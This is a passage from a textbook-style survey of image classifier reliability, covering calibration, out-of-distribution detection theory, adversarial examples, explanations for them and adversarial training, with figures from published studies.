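So the criticism that detectors fail to distinguish uncertainty about an image's class from not belonging to any class applies to the first detector but hardly at all to GRAM. However, GRAM is no better than guessing at detecting the network's mistakes, so that task requires a different kind of score.

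### Calibration and declining to answer

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all images with a confidence of 80%, it should label 80% correctly. A common measure sorts the images into groups b by confidence and averages the mismatch:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

In selective prediction, the classifier labels an image x only if a score s(x) is at least some threshold τ. Otherwise it abstains, and the image might go to a person. Coverage is the share of images it labels, and selective risk is its error rate on those images.

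Calibration makes a classifier's stated confidence match its accuracy on average, but selective prediction needs a confidence score that ranks right answers above wrong ones. Suppose two classifiers each label 800 of 1,000 images correctly. The first has a confidence of 80% on every image, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which 200 answers are wrong. The second has a confidence of 99% on 700 images, of which it gets 650 right, and 90% on the other 300, of which it gets 150 right. Its calibration error is 16 points, yet if it declines to classify those 300 images, its error rate falls from 20% to 7.1% at a coverage of 70%.

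Calibration on D doesn't carry over to images outside the classes, because every label is wrong for them. Suppose a classifier is right on 93.6% of the images from known classes that it labels with a given confidence. If teapots aren't one of its classes, and one in ten of all the images it labels with that confidence is a teapot, it is right on only 84.2% of them.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, study confident mistakes on known classes. They point out that the highest softmax probability reduces all of a network's features to one number. For a vision transformer with 768 features, small changes in 767 of the 768 directions leave that number almost unchanged, so the features may contain signs of a mistake that don't show up in it.

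Their method, CANARY, first removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, because these mainly separate the classes and the confidence already reflects them. In what remains, it measures the distance from the new image to its 100th-nearest neighbour among the training images of the predicted class. It converts the confidence and the distance to percentiles, s_m and s_r, and combines them:

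S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

The weight w comes from ordinary validation images and was between 0.70 and 0.95, so confidence still dominates.

Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 shifted sets each, drawn from the ImageNet-C corruptions, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. They scored each method by the area under its curve of selective risk against coverage, minus the area for a perfect ranking. CANARY matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of the 385 cases, but the gains were small. The average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4, where confidence had worked worst, and from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for the vision transformer. On that transformer, plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.423, worse than guessing. CANARY can't detect an error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class.

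### When can detection be learned?

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask what a learner can achieve if it trains only on known images and is later tested on a mixture of known and outside images. They prove that the learner may be unable to tell the two kinds apart even if they never overlap. The space between any two training images may contain either outside images or known images that the learner hasn't seen, and a finite training sample is consistent with both possibilities.

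Detection becomes learnable if every outside image is more than a fixed distance τ from every known one. The learner can then accept anything within τ of a training image. It never accepts an outside image, and the share of known images it wrongly rejects shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. If the known images also lie within a region of limited size, the same number of training images is enough for every such distribution. Detection is also learnable if there are limits on how abruptly the images' probability density can change.

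That number can be very large. Halving the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values divides the space of images into about 10 to the power 925 cells. Two images in the same cell can still be up to half the maximum distance apart. So even with a gap τ of that size, the simplest guarantee requires training images in nearly every cell that known images occupy. Real photographs occupy a tiny but unknown fraction of the cells.

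Low capacity doesn't help with learning detection as it does with ordinary classification. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a family of problems whose Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, suitably redefined, is 1, but in which detection can't be learned. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves for one setting that detection is learnable only if the learner can choose from almost every possible classifier. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work as well as they do because real data and the usual benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear gap between known and outside images.

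## Small perturbations that change the prediction

A classifier whose only labels are "cat", "dog" and "frog" may confidently label a clear photograph of a cat "dog" after someone changes the pixels by too little for people to notice. This differs from misclassifying a teapot, for which none of the labels is correct.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes by turning training around. Training adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone, whereas they fixed the weights and adjusted the image. For an image x with colour values between 0 and 1, and a wrong class t, they looked for the smallest change δ that makes the network answer t:

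minimise the length of δ, on condition that h(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

Finding the smallest change δ that makes a neural network classify an image x as a chosen class t is hard to do exactly. An approximate method minimises c × (length of δ) − ln p(t; x + δ), where p(t; x + δ) is the probability the network gives to t for the changed image, and searches for a value of c that gives a small δ but still makes the network predict t.

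"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports small changes that made every network tested misclassify every image tried, and calls the altered images adversarial examples. For AlexNet, the average change was 0.0065 of the colour range, or about 1.7 of the 256 levels. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, changes averaging about 0.06 of the range cut a small network's accuracy to 0%, but under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, 51% of the answers were still right.

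### How large is a change?

Researchers mostly measure a change δ in one of two ways:

L∞ norm = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

L2 norm = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

The L∞ norm of the perturbation δ is the largest change to any single colour value, and the L2 norm is its Euclidean length. With 256 levels per colour value, an L∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

If all 150,528 colour values of a 224×224 photograph change by 8/255, the L2 norm of the change is 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. An attacker with an L2 budget of 12.2 could also change 148 values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, which would exceed an L∞ budget of 8/255. Neither norm measures how different two images look to a person. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change values near sharp edges by far more than 8/255, though hardly anyone would notice.

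These budgets lead to a different objective from the one that ERM approximates. Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, set out three kinds of risk, where ℓ is the loss:

| Risk | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Expected | average over D of ℓ(x, y) |
| Worst-case | maximum of ℓ(x, y) over everything D can produce |
| Adversarial | average over D of the maximum of ℓ(x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget |

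The worst-case risk can't be computed in practice, so Zoran and colleagues use the adversarial risk as a proxy. A network can have a low expected risk and a very high adversarial risk, because the altered images that fool the network are almost never drawn from D.

### Transfer between networks

One might expect each network to have its own weak points, left over from the accidents of its training. Szegedy's team tested this on MNIST by splitting the training images into halves. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same design, while B's layers were larger. The table gives error rates in per cent on the test images:

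| Test images | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Altered to fool A, smallest change (average 0.062) | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| The same changes, enlarged to 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The smallest changes barely cross A's decision boundary, so they often fail to cross C's. When the changes are enlarged, they cause C to misclassify 43% of the images, about 16 times as often as noise of the same size does, even though A and C shared no training images. Attackers can therefore build an adversarial example on their own network and use it against another whose weights are secret.

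### Printed pictures and a plastic turtle

An attacker who has to show an object to a camera can't control each pixel. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed clean and altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and classified the new photographs with Inception V3. They used about a hundred images for each attack method and each limit on how much a pixel could change. With a simple one-step attack and a limit of 16 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy was 79.8% on photographs of the clean prints and 36.4% on photographs of the altered ones.

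More finely tuned changes lost more of their effect when printed. An attack that took many small steps towards the least likely class cut accuracy to 1.0% on the digital files. After printing, accuracy on the altered images was 60.0%, compared with 71.1% for clean prints.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the camera into the attack. They drew random viewpoints, lighting conditions and printing errors, and looked for a surface pattern x′ that maximised

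average over transformations v of [ln p(t; v(x′)) − λ × visible difference between v(x′) and v(x)]

where x is the original pattern and λ sets the price of a visible change. They then 3D-printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each from many angles. Inception V3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16% and was right in 2%. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59%, gave another wrong answer in 31% and was right in 10%. Without the altered pattern, it classified both objects correctly every time. These attacks used the network's weights, and a pattern that has to work from every side generally needs larger changes than a flat image does.

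### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy's team suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, so improbable that test sets miss them but so densely spread that almost every image is near one. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected this idea and argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

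Take a linear score w·x with n inputs. A change δ adds w·δ to the score. Within an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker adds the most by raising every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every value that has a negative weight by ε. If the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by

ε × m × n

Suppose a model has 150,528 inputs and its weights average 0.01 in absolute value. Changing every input by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score increases it by about 47. In a two-class softmax, a lead of 5 gives over 99% confidence. If the signs of the changes were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.12, assuming weights of equal size.

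The calculation shows that tiny changes can add up, but not that they must change the prediction. If the cat score led by several hundred on unperturbed cat images, a shift of 47 would not change the prediction, and the argument puts no limit on how large that lead can be.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that real linear classifiers fail in this way. The error rate of one that separated handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of its range. Adversarial examples therefore don't require depth or complicated decision boundaries.

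For neural networks, they moved each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(slope of the loss with respect to x)

The fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack in the printing experiment, gave a CIFAR-10 network an error rate of 87.15%. On MNIST, a network's scores changed nearly linearly as the perturbation size ε grew, and the wrong answers filled wide, continuous ranges of ε rather than small, isolated ones.

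Later measurements are evidence against a purely linear explanation. If a step in a straight line moves an image out of a linear classifier's region for the correct class, a larger step in the same direction can't bring it back, so larger steps should fool more images. But Kurakin and colleagues found that the fast method halved Inception V3's accuracy on ImageNet at the smallest perturbation sizes, and that accuracy then stayed roughly level up to 32/255. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that original and altered images lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. This rules out exact linearity, but small changes can still add up across regions with similar slopes.

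Linearity also explains only part of transfer. When a neural network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network is far from linear and responds only to images near stored examples, but when it and the neural network were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 54.3% of the time.

On this account, ERM reached a low training error, but engineers had designed the family of networks it was applied to to be nearly linear, because such networks are easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that deep networks can represent functions that resist small changes to the input, but that ordinary training does not require them to.

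### Ordinary errors seen from close by

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) connect adversarial examples to the mistakes that networks make on noisy images, such as those in ImageNet-C.

Suppose that a flat decision boundary lies at distance d from a clean image, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is itself normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The noisy image is misclassified if this part exceeds d, so the error rate μ determines the distance:

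d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noise vector has a typical length of σ√n, which is 39 for a photograph with 150,528 values. A classifier that gets 99% of these noisy images right therefore has an error 167 times closer to the original photograph than the typical noisy image is. A change of length 0.23, spread over the photograph, averages about 0.15 of a level per colour value.

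Real decision boundaries aren't flat, but curving them can't help much. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, of all sets that contain a share μ of the noisy images, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the fewest noisy images within any given distance t. So for an error set of any shape,

share of noisy images within t of an error ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ)

The right-hand side reaches one half at t = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), the same distance as before. If the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. Raising this median distance to 1 would require lowering the error rate in noise to Φ(−10), which is less than 10⁻²³.

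The theorem applies to noisy images, so it doesn't determine how far a clean image is from the nearest error. Ford and colleagues measured that distance with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that alters an image in many small steps and pulls the total change back to a set limit whenever it goes over. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most test images had an error at roughly the distance expected if the boundary were flat. An exception was an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, which tolerated larger changes but did no better in noise.

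*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) uses a similar argument to explain transfer. It proves that if a mathematical function generates the images from random numbers, two classifiers that make almost no errors must share some adversarial changes. The result applies to photographs only to the extent that such a function describes them.

If Ford's team is right, ERM has no special weakness to adversarial examples. It leaves some errors on noisy images, and in a space with 150,528 dimensions a few errors are enough to put one close to nearly every image. D contains hardly any images with this much noise, so ordinary training barely penalizes those errors. Adding the noise to the training images isn't enough to remove them. With σ = 0.15 on CIFAR-10, Ford's team reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Their account predicts how far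 the errors are from an image, but it doesn't explain why the network makes them.

### Features that people don't notice

The accounts based on linearity and noise would hold even if adversarial changes were meaningless patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, claim that the changes carry real information about the classes. With labels y of +1 and −1, they define a feature f as useful if

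average over D of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

and as robustly useful if, for some γ above zero,

average over D of the minimum of y × f(x + δ) over all δ within the budget ≥ γ

A feature can be useful without being robust. The two measurements from the earlier example of Gaussian noise illustrate this. The large one has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the small one is the same at a tenth of the scale. Suppose that their errors are independent, and that an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.2 towards the wrong class:

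| Classifier uses | Accuracy on D | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The large measurement | 84% | 79% |
| The small measurement | 84% | 16% |
| Both, in the best combination | 92% | 44% |

With enough data, empirical risk minimization (ERM) finds the combination with the lowest population risk, but that combination does worse than guessing when attacked. Avoiding the small measurement would lower ordinary accuracy by 8 points.

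If real images contain features like the small measurement, a network that learns them through ERM is meeting the objective engineers set. Unlike shortcuts, which stop working when the distribution changes, these features remain reliable on every unaltered image from D. They would also explain why perturbations transfer between networks, because two networks trained on similar images will find many of the same features.

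### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test the claim, Ilyas's team built a training set in which only such features could predict the label. They took each CIFAR-10 image, chose a target class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network predicted that class, and labeled the altered image with it. Nearly every label looks wrong to a person. They chose the targets at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, which might label every altered frog "horse".

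They then trained a new network on these images, and it classified ordinary test images with good accuracy when scored against their true labels. Under the fixed rule, a network that had learned what frogs look like to people would have called every real frog a horse. To get real frogs right, the new network had to learn patterns in the tiny alterations that also occur in real photographs. This is the strongest evidence that some adversarial changes are meaningful.

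In a companion experiment, the team tried to remove these features. They started from an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network, one trained on attacked images, computed nearly the same features for it as for a chosen training image. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these altered images had some resistance to attack. When the team used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the new network had good accuracy but almost no resistance.

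Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They confirmed that networks can learn from the images that look mislabelled, but the other experiment gave a much weaker result. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, a network trained on the supposedly robust images classified 2.0% of attacked test images correctly, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the low accuracy to non-robust features that remained in the training images.

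Critics have questioned both the result and its scope:

- Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing that works on ordinary test images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say that their experiments don't exclude other causes.
- Gabriel Goh pointed out that a feature could satisfy the definition of "useful but not robust" by combining a robust feature with useless noise. Ilyas's team reply that a network trained on such combinations would not have done well on the real test images.
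- The new network might simply copy the old one's behaviour, a process called distillation. As *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) recounts, Ilyas answered that only non-robust features could have passed from one network to the other in this way.
- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether the features are useful in general. If they are, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

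The distillation objection seems weak, because whatever the new network copied also works on unaltered photographs. The question about general usefulness is harder to dismiss. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* mentions later work suggesting that non-robust features may be shortcuts specific to one way of training. That would limit the claim about images in general, but ERM on class labels would still be at fault, because networks trained that way learn these features.

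The features may also be partly visible to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the changes computed for many networks can reveal recognisable shapes, such as a frog. Averaging presumably cancels what is specific to each network and leaves what the networks have in common.

### Bugs as well as features

Crawford and colleagues argue that attacks exploit both kinds of weakness, and they tried to measure how much each contributes. For each network they attacked, they trained four others that differed only in their random starting weights. They took the difference between the four networks' average outputs for the original and altered images, then divided it by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes. The result is near 1 if the alteration affects the other networks about as much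 as a real change of class would, and near 0 if it changes only the attacked network's prediction, which the team calls an adversarial bug.

For ordinary ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, many of the successful attacks with small perturbation budgets exploited bugs. With larger budgets, most attacks changed features that the other networks also used. Exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change, but gradient-based attacks tend to change features when the budget is large enough.

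This measure can't test whether shared features cause transfer, because it uses transfer to decide which changes count as features. A separate check supports the distinction. Crawford's team randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured altered images, as they had done with the training images, and looked at the answers again:

| Altered images (budget 16/255) | Still given the target class | Back to the original class |
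| --- | --- | --- |
| From an ordinary PGD attack | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Built so as not to fool other networks | 3.9% | 85.7% |

Perturbations that transfer withstand flips and crops about as well as a real feature would, and most other perturbations don't. Crawford and colleagues caution that the two kinds probably form a continuum.

Using features lowers the population risk, so ERM favors networks that use them, and more data from D would only make networks use them more accurately. Bugs don't help a network classify anything. Networks with equally low risk have different bugs, much as equally accurate networks performed differently on the stress tests by D'Amour's team, and among networks with equally low risk, ERM doesn't favor the ones with fewer bugs.

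### Recent measurements on biomedical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the experiment with randomly chosen target classes on five medical datasets, including tissue slides, eye scans and chest X-rays. They altered each training image by at most 4/255 and labeled it with the target class. A network trained only on these images reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 59.24% on real tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in real X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

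The team also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mostly on robust features. The corrupted images have blur, noise, altered contrast and similar defects:

| Dataset | Training | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Eye scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
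| Eye scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Under a strong attack with a budget of 4/255, the ordinary networks' accuracy was at most 0.04% on all five datasets.

The results fit the example of the two measurements well, since discouraging non-robust features lowered ordinary accuracy on every dataset. They also suggest that many of these features fail under everyday defects as well as deliberate attacks. On the pneumonia X-rays, however, the adversarially trained network did not do best on corrupted images. Adding blur and noise to the ordinary training images might also close some of the gap, but the team didn't try this.

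The transfer of perturbations between models also remains a practical concern. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) notes that a single universal perturbation can mislead several models on many images. It still links transfer to perturbations that align with the models' weights, as Goodfellow's team proposed.

The 2026 figures come from fairly small convolutional networks. Mouton's team used 32×32-pixel images, and Crawford's team used ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. Neither tested a multimodal model. Mouton's team expects vision transformers to behave similarly but says this remains to be verified. Among the networks tested, an engineer choosing by ordinary test error would pick the ordinary network for both tissue slides and eye scans, even though it misclassifies nearly three quarters of the corrupted images.

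## Adversarial training and its limits

Under attack, the ordinary networks in the biomedical study got almost every image wrong. ERM does nothing to prevent this, because its loss depends only on the images as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimising the loss on the worst version of each image instead:

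ERM: minimise over θ the average of ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Adversarial training: minimise over θ the average of max over δ of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and δ is any change within the perturbation budget. Group DRO minimises a maximum over a few groups, whereas adversarial training takes a separate maximum for each image. If the second average were close to zero, no change within the budget could make the network misclassify a training image. But engineers can't calculate the maximum exactly for a large network, so they have to search for it and can miss the worst change.

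### One training step

On CIFAR-10, Mądry's team used a budget of 8 of the 256 levels. A training step on a batch of images goes like this:

1. Add a random change of at most 8 levels to every colour value.
2. Calculate whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, and move the value 2 levels in that direction. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 levels from the original. Repeat this seven times.
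3. Calculate how the loss on the altered images depends on each weight, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The inner search is the PGD attack:

new x = Π(x + α × sign(slope of the loss with respect to x))

where α is the step size and Π pulls the image back into the budget. Suppose that a colour value is 100 and the random change makes it 103. If raising it always increases the loss, it goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which Π cuts to 108. If the slope changes sign on the way, the value turns round, which a one-step attack can't do.

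Step 3 treats the altered images as fixed, although the worst changes depend on the network. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions if the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, but the loss on altered images still fell steadily during training.

The search takes a lot of computation because each of its steps runs the network forwards and backwards. A training step with a ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

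Training with a search that takes less computation can fail completely. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a one-step attack and a large perturbation budget, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of changes this attack produces but had no resistance to PGD. The team had more confidence in PGD because they ran it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the searches ended in many different places but at very similar losses. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks won't find much worse changes, though it doesn't rule out a few isolated ones.

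The size of the network matters too. Small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same class, even though ordinary training made them accurate. For CIFAR-10, the team therefore used a ResNet with layers ten times as wide as usual. With ordinary training it reached 95.2% on unaltered images. These are its accuracies after adversarial training:

| Test images | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
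| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| One-step attack | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD on an ordinary copy of the network, then transferred | 86.0% |

### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly whatever the change within the budget:

robust accuracy = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[h(xⱼ + δ) = yⱼ for every δ within the budget]

Accuracy measured by attacking a network is an upper limit on its true accuracy under this test, because an image that survives one attack may still fail under another. For example, the same ResNet's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8% when the attack took 20 steps instead of 7.

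Some early accuracy figures for defences were far too high. Mądry and colleagues mention a defence reported to be 70% accurate against changes of up to 0.7 of the colour range, but it had been evaluated only with the one-step attack. No classifier could have achieved that accuracy, because an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than half the range can turn every image the same shade of grey.

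Other defences interfered with the slopes that attacks follow. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three ways to do this. A defence can include a step that has no useful slope, add randomness so the slope changes from run to run, or pass the image through so many rounds of processing that the slope vanishes or explodes.

A defence can make harmful changes to an image harder to find without making the network any better at classifying altered images. For example, a defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network classifies the image. A tiny change to a value almost never affects the rounded image, so the slope is zero and PGD doesn't move, which makes the defence appear to resist every attack. But an attacker can calculate the slopes as if the rounding weren't there, and the resulting changes will often push values over a rounding threshold.

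Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed an attack for each of the three cases. They tried these attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and got round seven.

Researchers responded by standardising the test. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks in sequence, including improved versions of PGD, and an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Suppose one attack fools the model on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools it on images 31 to 50. Robust accuracy is 60% under the first attack, 80% under the second, and 50% when both are used. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

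In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out that AutoAttack still can't measure how far its result is from the true worst case. They assembled other sets of attacks that did at least as well as AutoAttack against most of the 13 defences they tested. They also criticise the use of a single budget, because one network can be better against small changes and another against large ones. When they varied the budget, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the L∞ ranking. A lead of a point or two on RobustBench is therefore weak evidence that a network is more robust in general.

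### The best models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 robust models on RobustBench, the newest of which dates from 2024, with ordinary models. The table gives the most robust model in each category and the best accuracy of any ordinary model, in per cent. CIFAR-100 is a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Robust model, unaltered images | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
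| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.00 |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points since 2017, and accuracy on unaltered images has risen too. Still, the best model misclassifies a quarter of the images when each pixel's color values can change by at most 8 levels. The changes allowed on ImageNet are half as large, so robust accuracy on the two datasets isn't directly comparable.

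### Why robust networks need more images

Part of the progress came from training on far more images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) describe a theoretical reason why more images help. In a simple model with two classes and d measurements per image, a fixed number of training images is enough for good accuracy on unaltered images, however large d is, but resisting L∞ attacks requires a number that grows in proportion to √d.

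An example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose each image has 10,000 measurements, each with a mean of +1 for cats and −1 for dogs and a standard deviation of 5. A learner flips the signs of the dog images, averages all its training images, and uses the averages as the weights of a linear classifier. With only one training image, the weights are mostly noise. But the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 measurements, so it is right over 99.9% of the time.

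An attacker who shifts each measurement by 0.5 can lower the score for the right class by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Noise in the weights doesn't cancel in that sum. The score averages about 10,000 before the attack, and the attack lowers it by about 20,000, so nearly every answer becomes wrong. With 25 training images, the weights are much less noisy, so the attack lowers the score by only about 5,800 and nearly every answer stays right.

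Engineers have few extra real CIFAR-10 images to train on, so they generate more with diffusion models. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million generated images, mixing in one real image for every seven generated ones. Its accuracy was 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images. Another of their networks, trained only on generated images, still reached 71.7% under attack, above the previous record of 71.07%.

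### A limit near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far more computation could take this approach. They trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted curves to the results. With generated images as good as real ones, one of their curves is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. Larger networks and datasets shrink the first two terms, but E remains. The fit puts the limit at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the strongest processors of the time.

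The team's best network took a little over 10²¹ operations to train, so this prediction extrapolates the curve to about a billion times as much computation. A small error in the fitted constants could change the predicted limit by several points. The curve also describes only one family of networks and one training method, and a better method would have a different curve.

The team then tested whether people would do better. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers tried to classify the altered versions of these images and got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the limit of the curve.

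Two facts make the agreement less impressive. The same three people misclassified more than a tenth of the 2,629 images even without alterations, so around a third of their estimated error isn't due to attacks. The attacks also targeted the network rather than the people, whereas a network's robust accuracy is measured using attacks on that same network.

The study gives better evidence that some test images no longer have the right label. In 727 of the 2,629 altered images, neither the people nor GPT-4, used as a fourth judge, could reliably find the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same answer as the network instead of the original label. For example, an image labelled as a horse might now clearly show another animal. Such an image isn't an adversarial example by the usual definition, because the right answer has changed along with the network's.

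Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Removing them could only raise accuracy, because the team looked for invalid images only among the network's mistakes. The other 1,902 mistakes, on 19% of the test set, are real failures.

Human vision is part of the reason such images exist. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which alterations computed from ordinary networks fooled people who had little time to look. Alterations computed from adversarially trained networks fool people more easily, sometimes even without a time limit. This suggests that robust networks share some features with human vision, which makes it harder to fool them without also changing what a person sees.

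### The accuracy that robust models give up

A paper on adversarial training usually reports a network's accuracy on unaltered images and under attack, but not the accuracy of an ordinary network. Bunzel added ordinary networks' accuracy for comparison. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the robust models were on unaltered images, on average. When there was no result for an ordinary network with a robust model's exact architecture, he used a related architecture. The last column excludes those cases.

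| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Below the best ordinary model | Below the same or a related architecture | Same architecture only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Comparing with the best ordinary model overstates the effect of adversarial training, because that model often has a better architecture. The comparison by architecture may understate the effect, because about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the first row had extra training data that the ordinary networks may have lacked. The averages also include models from as far back as 2018, and recent ones do better. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the L∞ category are 5.9 points below the best ordinary model.

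The most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, about 13 times the best ordinary model's 0.5%. On ImageNet the ratio is about 2.4, though some of the ordinary model's lead there could come from reproducing faulty labels, as EVA-02 does.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robustness and accuracy conflict in a simple setting. To illustrate their argument, suppose that one strong feature gives the right class 95% of the time and is too large for an attacker to change. There are also 100 weak features, each with variance 1 and a mean of 0.2 in the direction of the right class. Their average has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it points to the right class with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.4 towards the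 wrong class, the mean of the average becomes −0.2 and its accuracy falls to 2.3%.

| Classifier uses | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| The average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
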